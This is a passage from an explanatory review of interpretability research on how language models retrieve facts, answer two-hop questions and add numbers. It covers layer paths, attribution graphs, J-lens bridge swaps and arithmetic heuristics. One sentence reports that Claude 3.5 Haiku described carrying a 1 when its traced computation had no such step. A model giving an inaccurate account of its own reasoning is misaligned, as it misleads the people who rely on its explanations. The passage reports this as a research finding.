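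Most facts needed several layers. The average path had 5.91 steps in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one step. The title's claim that the process is non-contiguous holds better for Qwen, where 78.6% of paths skip at least one layer. In LLaMA, only 33.1% do, and the rest run through consecutive early layers.

Next, the researchers let the search continue to the end of the model instead of stopping at the layer that locking had identified. It found a different sufficient path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen:

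| | LLaMA, original path | LLaMA, alternative path | Qwen, original path | Qwen, alternative path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average final layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average steps, with embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average skip size, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Later tokens must read the name at some path layer | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |
| Model fails if it has only the final vector | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
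| Patchscopes can recover the full name | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% |

For about a third of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues could also join the start of one path to the end of the other, and the model still gave the right answer. The search tries few of the possible combinations, so there are probably more sufficient paths than it found.

The fourth and fifth rows of results show that the model often uses the name's vector before it is finished as well as after. Replacing the vector with the wrong person's once the path was complete made the model fail in more than 94% of cases, so it needs the finished vector. But in many cases it also needed the vectors from earlier in the path, because other tokens had already read from them. About 15% of paths needed the right name in place at layer 0, where the attribute could hardly have been available yet. The other tokens may be collecting information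 about who the person is, which could help later layers attend to the name, as He and colleagues found for copied names.

The last row is relevant to entity resolution. For names of several tokens, Hochman and colleagues inserted the vector from each step of a path into a Patchscopes prompt and checked whether the model reproduced the full name, which it seldom did. They conclude that a model can often retrieve a fact without passing through a state that clearly identifies the entity.

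The result could also reflect how demanding the test is. A vector may identify a person without being enough for the model to produce the name, as when He and colleagues' model answered "George" for "Orwell". In the Diana example, Patchscopes recovered the name only after producing several partial descriptions. The low rates are good evidence that a model doesn't need a vector from which it can reproduce the name, but weaker evidence that it retrieves facts without working out who the person is.

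### What redundancy means for a graph

Every layer in a minimal path is necessary to that path, but the model may still be able to retrieve the fact through another path that doesn't use that layer. So an experiment that finds a sufficient set of layers shows one way the model can retrieve the fact, but doesn't show that the model normally retrieves it that way.

Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models use the later paths on ordinary prompts. Their search excludes the early layers, and the later paths might be leftovers from training that only matter when those layers are excluded. The depth of the alternative paths also depended on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the latest vector from the path instead of the wrong person's vector, LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average, rather than 13.93, while the original paths hardly changed.

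An attribution graph starts from an undisturbed run, so it can identify the route the model used, although it has no nodes for inactive backups. If the model still gives the answer after that route is ablated, this doesn't refute the graph, because a backup may have taken over. This makes claims about the route to a fact harder to test.

If later layers do help on ordinary prompts, a graph made with a cross-layer transcoder may hide their contribution, because it can show several rounds of processing as one early "Michael Jordan" feature.

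A related problem is that methods that prune a model down to a circuit can miss redundant routes to an answer. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, removed connections between the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Medium one at a time, and kept only those whose removal clearly made the right answer less likely. With less than 10% of the connections, the circuits kept over 70% of the model's performance. But if two routes are each enough to produce the answer, removing the first has little effect, so the method discards it. The second is then essential and stays, so the order of testing decides which route appears in the circuit.

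Some circuits did better than the whole model. When Yao and colleagues tested the circuit for the countries of landmarks on new examples, the right answer was among its top ten words 36% of the time, compared with 16% for the full model. They suggest that the model's other components had been interfering. A circuit that outperforms the model does not fully describe the model's behavior.

Redundancy might also explain why, as Hase and colleagues found, the layers where causal tracing locates a fact are often not the best ones to edit. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at any stage that the name's vector has to pass through, even if the fact isn't stored there. This is plausible if retrieval takes several necessary steps, but they didn't test it by editing the models.

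### Recall as a general operation

Beckmann (2026) argues in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that all deep learning models perform "feature recall", in which one feature triggers others that the weights associate with it, and that factual recall is one case of this. For example, a "bachelor" feature could activate an "unmarried" feature, or a circle in a handwritten digit could activate features for 0, 6, 8 and 9. Neural networks are usually described instead as combining simple features into more complex ones, as when edges in an image together activate a feature for a circle.

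The argument rests on how a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights. If *x*ᵢ is the activation of input feature *i*, and *w*ᵢₖ is its weight to output feature *k*, then:

output*ₖ* = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *w*ᵢₖ

Suppose a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 2, with weights of 1.5 to "plays basketball" and 1 to "Chicago Bulls", so it adds 3 to the first and 2 to the second. Someone will describe this multiplication as combining features if they start from "plays basketball" and ask which inputs contribute to it, or as recall if they start from "Michael Jordan" and ask what it activates.

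Beckmann acknowledges that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so the formula can't show which is right. One response is to treat them as two useful views of the same operation. A more ambitious one is to look for a measurable difference. For this, Beckmann proposes a connectivity ratio for each output feature, which is its largest incoming weight divided by the sum of all its incoming weights, ignoring signs. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a ratio of 0.9, which would suggest recall, while three equal weights give 0.33, which would suggest combination.

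The ratio works poorly for facts that many entities share. If a thousand features for different players each have the same weight to "plays basketball", the ratio is 0.001, even though each connection is a clear case of recall. The many small interference weights between features would lower it further. Beckmann mentions a variant that multiplies each weight by the input feature's activation on a given prompt. This would handle the basketball case much better, since few of the other players' features would be active when the text is about Jordan. Nobody has yet tested either version on a trained model.

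The work on facts supports the argument best, since there a name triggers information that the prompt doesn't contain. Beckmann's examples from outside factual recall are illustrations, not measurements. Even for facts, the simplest version of the argument, in which a single weight links Jordan to basketball, is an idealisation. Researchers studying how Pythia recalls facts about athletes could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or to one layer, and Hochman and colleagues found that most facts need several layers.

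## Two-hop questions and the hidden intermediate answer

"What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is a two-hop question. To answer it, a model needs to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas, the unstated middle answer, is called the bridge entity. Two-hop questions are a good test of links between features because we know how the answer should change if a researcher changes the bridge entity. Replacing Texas with California, for example, should change the answer to Sacramento.

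A correct answer alone doesn't show that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step, because it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. It could also combine two separate effects, one favoring anything Texan and the other favoring capitals, much as the two paths for Michael Jordan's sport add up to "basketball".

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known worked case is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers grouped the features in the graph and found these connections:

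- Dallas features, with some help from features for the word "state", activate Texas features.
- Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals.
- Texas features and "say a capital" features both promote "Austin", partly directly and partly by activating "say Austin" features.

The graph contains a direct edge from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features in addition to the two-step route through Texas.

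Suppressing groups of features in Haiku gave results that fit the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active while the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features became less active and the Texas features hardly changed.

In the more specific test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Substituting features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although places that are not US states could need stronger activation.

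The prompt still contained "Dallas" during these swaps, so the shortcut could favour Austin, yet the answer followed the new state. This is good evidence that Haiku can use the state features to choose a capital. It doesn't show how much the original answer relied on the Texas features, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and strong enough activation could override a shortcut that normally matters. The apparent size of the shortcut also depends on how researchers group the features, as the earlier example of a "Texan cities" feature showed.

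### The same question in a model's own neurons

The Dallas graph relies on a cross-layer transcoder, which might contain a tidy Texas step that the model itself doesn't take. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoid this problem by tracing circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. (Arora and Wu also worked on ADAG, the automatic labelling system described earlier.) They score each neuron like this:

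score = (*a* − *a*′) × *g*

Here *a* is the neuron's activation on the prompt, *a*′ is its activation on a contrasting prompt, and *g* is how much the output changes per unit of activation. When there is no contrasting prompt, they set *a*′ to zero. To calculate *g*, they hold attention and the other nonlinear parts of the model fixed, as in an attribution graph. They use this simplification only when working backwards from the output. The activations come from Llama itself, so there is no transcoder to train and no reconstruction error.

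They first checked the method on verb agreement, where the model has to prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of it. The circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector instead of the activations of its neurons, which makes circuits about 100 times larger.

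They then applied the method to 50 questions like the one about Dallas and found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as going from a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer. This similar result, from a different model and a method without transcoders, makes it less likely that the state step in Haiku is an artefact of the transcoder. However, both methods hold attention fixed when they look for a circuit, and the questions all combine the same two relations.

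### The Jacobian lens

A third way to look for the bridge is to ask which words a vector inside the model would make it more likely to say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, for this purpose. For each layer *l*, they calculate one matrix:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*final,*t*′ / ∂*h*ₗ,*t*

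Here *h*ₗ,*t* is the residual stream vector at layer *l* and token *t*, and *h*final,*t*′ is the vector after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative describes how a small change in the first vector would change the second. The average covers pairs of positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. This *J* includes every route through the later layers, whereas the *J* in an attribution graph describes one prompt and leaves out routes through other features.

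To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

readout = softmax(*W*U · norm(*J*ₗ *h*ₗ))

The function norm rescales the vector, *W*U is the matrix that normally turns the final vector into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities rank the whole vocabulary. Each token also has a direction at each layer, given by a row of *W*U*J*ₗ, which the researchers call its J-lens vector.

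Averaging matters because a derivative for a single prompt reflects both the vector's general tendency to make the model say a word and how the model is using the vector in that prompt. In a prompt about capitals, a Texas vector might raise the score of "Austin", but its average effect over many contexts should mostly be to raise the score of "Texas".

Two older readouts work less well for finding a bridge. The logit lens, which Geva and colleagues used to read names, applies *W*U directly to the earlier vector. It works poorly in early layers because directions can change their meaning between layers. The tuned lens fits a map that predicts the model's output from the earlier vector, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate answer and show the final one. Prediction in general has this disadvantage. If a representation of Texas is usually followed by "Austin"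 in some kind of text, a good predictor will learn to output "Austin" even when the vector contains only Texas so far.

The J-lens's readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers in the models studied. The lens also has one vector per vocabulary token, so its basic form has no vector for a bridge entity whose name takes several tokens.

### Turning a spider into an ant

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers. To test whether the model uses it, they exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream:

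*c* = *V*⁺*h*, and *h*′ = *h* + *V*(*c*swapped − *c*)

The two columns of *V* are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and *V*⁺ is its pseudoinverse. Multiplying the model's vector by *V*⁺ gives the amount of each, even when the two J-lens vectors overlap. As an invented example, suppose the spider vector is (1, 0, 0), the ant vector is (0, 1, 0) and the model's vector is (3, 0.5, 2). The amounts are 3 and 0.5, so the swap gives (0.5, 3, 2). The last number, which represents everything else, does not change.

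When the researchers made this swap at every token position, Sonnet's top answer changed from "8" to "6". They then tried 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the real bridge with a random one of the same kind. A swap succeeded only if the model's top answer became the one that fit the new bridge. This happened on 54% of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. As with Birardi and Paulo's swaps, general damage to the model would rarely produce this specific answer.

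### Could the bridge vector contain the answer?

A swap might also succeed because the spider vector overlaps with the vector for "8" and the ant vector with the vector for "6". Swapping the animal vectors would then also swap part of the answer, without the model using the animal to work it out.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the bridge swap worked only because it contained some of the answer. They swapped either the bridge or the answer at different depths. If that explanation were right, both swaps should start to work at the same depth, but the bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This supports the view that the model uses the bridge (the animal) before it has the answer (the number).

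Another experiment supports the same point. In questions that name France and ask for its capital, language or continent, the researchers replaced the J-lens vector for "France" with the one for "China". Depending on the question, the model then gave the Chinese capital, the Chinese language or Asia. A vector that contained only one answer couldn't produce all three. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with the swap at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens readout. Because the prompts also name the entity, these results show that the model can use one vector for several purposes, not that it inferred a hidden bridge.

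### How much of the bridge the J-lens captures

The tests so far show that J-lens vectors can change the answer, but other parts of the model's representation of the bridge might do so equally well. To test this, the researchers built a representation of each bridge without using the J-lens. For example, they represented China by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that pointed to China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracting the average over all the bridges.

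They split each of these representations into two parts. One was the best approximation that 25 J-lens vectors could give, and the other was the remainder. The J-lens part usually accounted for only 10–15% of the variance. They then swapped each part separately in 90 two-hop prompts:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to fit the new bridge |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
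| J-lens part of the separately built representation | 61% |
| Remainder of that representation | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original values | 6% |

The last row is the most useful for tracing steps. Most of the 28% effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the J-lens part from changing, which suggests that the remainder affects the answer mainly through the J-lens part rather than by a second route. Later layers probably read the altered remainder, compute the new bridge and write it in the form that the J-lens detects. This is the same logic as suppressing A while holding B fixed to see whether A reaches C through B.

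We should expect some advantage for the J-lens part because the method selects directions by their effect on the model's output. But the result isn't true by construction, because the method selects for the tendency to say "China", not directly for making the model say "Beijing" when a question asks for a capital.

Removing J-lens content also harmed two-hop answers more than predictions on ordinary text. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers. They kept directions for any word among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that they would not simply delete the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, as we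 would expect if written steps can replace some of the hidden ones.

### France, Paris and "Frenchness"

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments that Anthropic invited from outside experts. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds the evidence for hidden intermediate answers convincing, but describes a way the swaps could work without two steps.

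Take the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The word "champagne" might activate a general French direction, while "capital city" activates a direction for capitals. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the sum of the two, the model can reach the answer by adding them. The vector for "France" may similarly be the French direction plus one for countries:

France ≈ French + country

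Paris ≈ French + capital

Replacing "France" with "China" would then remove some of the French direction and add some of a Chinese one. The answer would change to Beijing even though the model never had to identify the country and then look up its capital.

If this explanation is right, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers. In the Claude models, swapping the bridge worked much better than swapping the answer in the middle layers, so Nanda thinks the explanation is unlikely there. The prediction seems more accurate for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model on which Nanda and two colleagues repeated the experiments. In that model, swapping the bridge had some effect, but swapping the answer always had more. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors have this simple relation.

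The replication used a weaker model and calculated the lens from fewer texts (25 instead of 1,000), so it isn't strong evidence against the Claude results. It does show that a successful bridge swap isn't enough to establish a two-step computation. Researchers also need to compare it with the answer swap, and so far that comparison has supported a two-step computation only in Anthropic's models. Questions whose answers have no regular relation to the bridge would be a better test.

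The commentary, by researchers mostly from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have moral status, also discusses what the J-lens can detect. If a model has a set of directions for holding intermediate results, there is no reason for them to match its vocabulary. The model could have one direction for dogs, where the vocabulary has "dog", "Dog" and "DOG", and another for sheepdogs, where the vocabulary may have no single token. The J-lens would then approximate the real set and miss part of it. Nanda adds that errors in the directions probably do more harm when researchers use them to change the model than when they only read from it. Some of the swaps may therefore have failed because the vector for the bridge was poor, not because the model skipped the bridge.

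### When the answer appears before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that, for longer chains of facts, the first bridge often fails to appear at an earlier layer than the answer. It should appear earlier if the model works through the chain in order. They gave GPT-J and Llama 3 8B two- to four-hop questions from the MQuAKE benchmark and studied those for which the model answered the whole question and each separate fact correctly. They used Patchscopes, the method described earlier in which a model puts one of its own vectors into words, to look for the earliest layer at which each entity could be read.

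For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the average earliest layers were:

| Entity | At the last token of the starting name | At the last token of the question |
|---|---|---|
| First bridge | 5.61 | 19.43 |
| Second bridge | 5.59 | 13.18 |
| Third bridge | 4.06 | 6.08 |
| Final answer | 4.64 | 4.24 |

The final answer is readable at the end of the question at layer 4.24, before the first bridge is readable at the starting name. This is the reverse of the order that a step-by-step account predicts. If the readings are accurate, a model that had to find each entity before looking up the next could not produce this order.

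On two-hop questions in Llama, the bridge was readable at the name from layer 4.61 on average, before the answer was readable at the end of the question, from layer 10.11. Still, the answer came first in 37.2% of the two-hop questions for which both entities were readable. The share was 46.0% for three hops and 69.8% for four. This reversed order is less clear in GPT-J. On its four-hop questions, the answer was readable at the end of the question from layer 9.47, later than the first bridge at the name (5.37) but earlier than any of the bridges at the end of the question.

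The method could exaggerate how early the answers appear. Patchscopes often produces unreliable text from early layers, and this text tends to mention common countries and cities, which are also common answers. Because the measure records the earliest layer at which an entity appears, a single chance mention can make an answer seem to appear too early. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the 10% of generated descriptions most similar to the questions. The order stayed the same for four-hop questions in Llama, but the gap between the answer and the first bridge shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17.

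### Readable information and used information

Even an accurate early reading doesn't show that the model uses the information. The end of a question about a capital might weakly suggest several likely capitals, including the right one, before the model has computed any step of the particular chain. Patchscopes could detect this early signal even if it had no effect on the model's answer.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the model uses the intermediate answer. They added noise to the starting name in one run and recorded the resulting activity. In a second run without noise, they replaced the activity at one position and layer with the recorded activity and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. This is the reverse of causal tracing, which restores undisturbed activity in a noisy run.

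In GPT-J, disturbing early layers near the end of the question did more harm than disturbing the name, and the harm grew with the number of hops. In Llama, disturbing the end of the question did much less harm than disturbing the name. The early answer is easiest to see in Llama but appears to have the least influence there, so Llama may hold an early guess that contributes little to its final answer.

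Liu and colleagues explain both models by supposing that the answer can arrive by more than one route:

P(answer) ≈ P(step-by-step route) × P(answer by that route) + P(direct route) × P(answer by that route) + other routes

On a direct route, the wording of the question leads the model to recall the answer without the bridges, and later attention layers then select that answer from what the model has recalled. The researchers do not measure the two probabilities for each route, so the formula organises the evidence but does not test it. The formula fits the Dallas graph, which has both a route through Texas and a shortcut. It is also compatible with the J-lens results, since a swap can redirect the step-by-step route while a weaker direct route remains.

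The studies also used very different evidence and models. The J-lens swaps show that changing the bridge often changes the answer to two-hop questions in Claude. Patchscopes shows what was readable in two much smaller models, where the surprising inversion appeared mostly on longer chains. Neither result rules out the other, but the inversion means researchers can't infer the order of computation from the order in which concepts become readable.

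### Knowing two facts without combining them

The same benchmark shows how often models fail at the second step. Liu and colleagues' counts imply that when Llama 3 8B knew every separate fact, it answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions correctly. Missing knowledge can't explain its errors on these questions.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in small models whose training data was completely known. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts of the form "entity, relation, entity", and trained eight-layer transformers on all the facts. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop questions, but these used only 95% of the facts. The models saw the other 5%, here called isolated facts, only on their own.

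The researchers then tested new two-hop questions. They also trained a "looped" version, which uses the same four layers twice:

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | Eventually perfect | 100% |
| Isolated | Used in two-hop training | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Used in two-hop training | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
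| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary model could eventually use an isolated fact as the first step of a two-hop question, but it could still fail to use one as the second step, even when it recalled that fact perfectly.

The explanation depends on where the model stores each fact. By layer 5, the model has worked out the bridge from the first fact, so the remaining layers have to find the second fact. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the answer is already present at layer 5, and the remaining layers only convert it into an output. If the model has seen a fact only on its own, nothing in training pushes those later layers to store it. The early layers store the fact, but they have already run by the time the model has the bridge.

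Several experiments support this account. In single-fact questions, a linear map from layer 5 predicted the final vector almost perfectly, but in two-hop questions the fit was much worse. We would expect this if the later layers only convert an existing answer in single-fact questions but still have to work out the answer in two-hop questions, though a linear fit alone would be weak evidence. A better test was to train only the later layers on the isolated facts, giving them internal vectors for the entity and relation instead of words. The model then did substantially better on the two-hop questions it had failed, even though this extra training contained no two-hop questions.

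Looping solves the problem differently, by passing the bridge through the layers that store the facts a second time. This works only if the internal vector for the bridge resembles what those layers receive when the entity appears in the text. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the ordinary one, where 1 means identical. Looped models also did well, though less so, on ordinary-language questions made from a large database of facts, answering 62–66% correctly when both facts were isolated.

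Unlike these small models, large language models are trained on text that mentions popular facts in many contexts, so their later layers may well have learned those facts too. Hochman and colleagues found that models can often retrieve the same fact through a second, later set of layers. This could matter for two-hop questions, because the second hop needs a copy of the fact in later layers. Nobody has yet tested whether facts with a late route are easier to use as second steps. If they are, a model might manage the step from Texas to Austin but fail at the same step for an obscure province, even though it can name that province's capital when asked directly.

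### When the prompt states both facts

The questions so far depend on facts stored in the model's weights. A two-hop question can also be about facts in the prompt, in which case the model doesn't need any stored fact. Instead, attention has to find the first statement, use its content to find the second, and retrieve the answer from there.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this as part of a comparison of 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, nearly all trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt lists the birth years of three people, followed by three others who were each born in the same year as one of them. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987. The names and years are random, so a model can't rely on having seen them together in training. Guessing among the three years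 gives 33.3% accuracy.

Even at their best settings, all models except the 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. Those transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu placed 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements. The models had no trouble with the format or with finding a single statement, since they gave the correct birth year at least 99.1% of the time when the prompt stated it directly along with four others.

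These results apply to models that had no further training and answered without writing out their reasoning. The training budget was modest, with about one fifteenth as many tokens as Llama 3.1 8B had. Allen-Zhu expects larger models trained on more text may learn the skill. Mixing examples of such reasoning into the training data early might also help, but the 64 runs did not test this.

When the facts are stated, a failure can't have the cause that Zhang and colleagues found, because the later layers don't need to have learned the second fact in training. Success at questions like the one about Dallas doesn't imply success here either, since a shortcut between two familiar names can help with those questions but not with random names. Stated facts are therefore a cleaner test of whether a model can combine two steps at all.

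Even so, a right answer wouldn't show when the model combined the facts. The birth years come before the statements that link people, so a model could work out Bob's year while reading that Bob and Ann were born in the same year. It would then need only one lookup to answer the question. Putting the linking statements first would prevent this, and so would help show whether the model can take both steps after it reads the question.

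## Arithmetic done in several internal steps

Researchers know the correct value of every intermediate step in an arithmetic problem, whereas with factual questions they often have to guess which associations a model has memorised. In models doing arithmetic, they have found parallel paths that meet at the answer and chains in which one operation's result feeds the next.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. To label the features active on the equals sign, they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A diagonal stripe means the feature depends on the total, and a regular grid means it depends on something like the numbers' last digits.

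The graph splits the problem into paths of different precision. Two of them look like this:

| Path | Features for the two numbers | Lookup feature | Feature for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Ends in 5 |
| Rough size | About 30; about 59 | About 36 plus about 60 | About 92 |

A third, moderately precise path also helps estimate the total. Lookup features turn a property of the two inputs into a property of their sum, so Haiku has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. The estimate of about 92 and the last digit of 5 together identify 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. These two results activate features for totals ending in 95, which promote the answer.

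The graph has no separate step for carrying a 1 into the tens column, because the rough-size path already covers the tens. But when researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, its answer included carrying the 1.

### Changing the answer to 98, and to 91

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time:

| Reversed features | Result |
|---|---|
| Input ends in 6 | The last-digit path weakens, the rough-size path stays mostly intact, and Haiku answers 98 |
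| Input ends in 9 | Haiku answers 91 |
| Rough size of either input | The rough-size path weakens and the last-digit path stays intact |
| Lookup for 6 plus 9 | The probability spreads over a range of about five numbers |
| Total ends in 95 | The probability spreads over a wider range |

The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Reversing the "ends in 6" features doesn't set that digit to 9, so the graph doesn't imply a particular replacement. Without the 6, Haiku may have added 9 to itself, got 18 and kept the 8, which would explain the answer of 98. But by the same reasoning, removing the 9 should give 6 + 6 = 12 and an answer of 92, and Haiku answered 91.

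It did predict that the answer would stay in the nineties but lose its correct last digit, and this happened both times. The separation of the paths is also informative, because the method doesn't guarantee that the other path will remain intact.

A more specific test uses text with no visible sum. The lookup feature for 6 plus 9 is also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Here the graph does predict the new last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

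### The same connections across 10,000 sums

Ameisen and colleagues checked whether these connections hold for other sums by looking at the virtual weights, which are the fixed strengths of direct connections between features. They kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts, which removes much of the interference that makes a full table unreadable.

Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for the input numbers feed lookup features, which feed features for the total. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookups for 6 plus 9 and 7 plus 8. The lookups also promote matching outputs directly. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers, so the lookup for 6 plus 9 can be used for both 46+29 and 36+59. A graph of one prompt can't establish that the lookup is reused this way.

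With the J-lens, researchers can read such features without running the model on any sums. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies it to the encoder and decoder vectors of a feature for totals ending in 95. The encoder vector matched numbers ending in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are near 95. The decoder vector promoted numbers ending in 95 and suppressed competing numbers. We would expect this pattern from a feature that combines a last digit with a rough size.

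### Why one step is not enough

The earlier example of a feature for "the sum is 5" is one case of a general rule. Suppose a feature's input is a contribution *g* from the first number, a contribution *h* from the second and a constant *b*:

input(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*) + *b*

Then for any four numbers:

input(*x*, *y*) + input(*z*, *w*) = input(*x*, *w*) + input(*z*, *y*)

Both sides contain the same four contributions and constants, so if both inputs on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. In the earlier example, *x* = 1, *y* = 4, *z* = 2 and *w* = 3, so the sums on the right are 1+3 and 2+4.

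Lookup features get around this. Suppose a first number ending in 6 contributes 2 to a feature's input, a second number ending in 9 contributes 2, all other endings contribute nothing, and the feature's threshold is 3. The feature is active for 36+59 and 76+19. It is also correctly active for the crossed sums, 36+19 and 76+59, because their first numbers end in 6 and their second numbers end in 9. Ten such features cover every ordered pair of last digits that gives a sum ending in 5. A later feature can add their outputs and become active whenever one of them is.

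The constraint holds for every choice of weights, so training could not produce a general "sum is 5" feature in one step of this kind. This makes the argument stronger than a correlation between lookup features and features for the total, which could arise because both depend on the same digits.

However, this constraint doesn't determine what the intermediate step is. Digit lookups would work, but so would other nonlinear functions of the two numbers. Even the lookups may need an earlier step. Haiku's feature for 6 plus 9 responds to the two digits in either order. By the same constraint, it must also respond to 6+6 or 9+9 unless an earlier step has combined the numbers.

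The argument also assumes that the two contributions add up. That fails if one number affects how much a head attends to the other. It also fails for gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated neurons. If one reading is the total minus 4, cut off near zero when negative, and the other is 6 minus the total, their product is positive for only one whole-number total, 5. One gated neuron can therefore single out one total, which an ordinary neuron can't do, although a standard transcoder would still need two steps to imitate it.

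### Heuristics or rotation

Researchers had described addition as a set of rules of thumb before attribution graphs existed. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in four models. In one of them, Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For "226−68=", one neuron promoted answers between 150 and 180, and others responded to a property of a single input, such as being even.

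The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of pattern, though they chose the types after inspecting neurons. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by 29 points on average, from about 95%. This fits a "bag of heuristics" in which each rule slightly favours the right answer and no single rule is essential. On problems the model got wrong, more of the neurons applied on average but they promoted the right answer slightly less, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors.

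Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in Haiku, but their virtual weights show that later rules use the output of earlier ones. They call this a "graph of heuristics".

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, start from how models represent numbers. In the three models they studied, numbers lie along a generalised helix, which combines a measure of size with positions on several circles. On a circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position, and adding a number means rotating by its angle. For 36+59, the angles are 216° and 324°. Their sum is 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position for 5. The same calculation on circles of different periods gives:

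| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The largest circle alone could identify 95, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, and the smaller circles help separate them. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* also reports that removing the helix from the residual stream harms addition about as much as removing the whole vector. Addition evidently depends on the helix's directions, but this result doesn't show how the model combines the two numbers.

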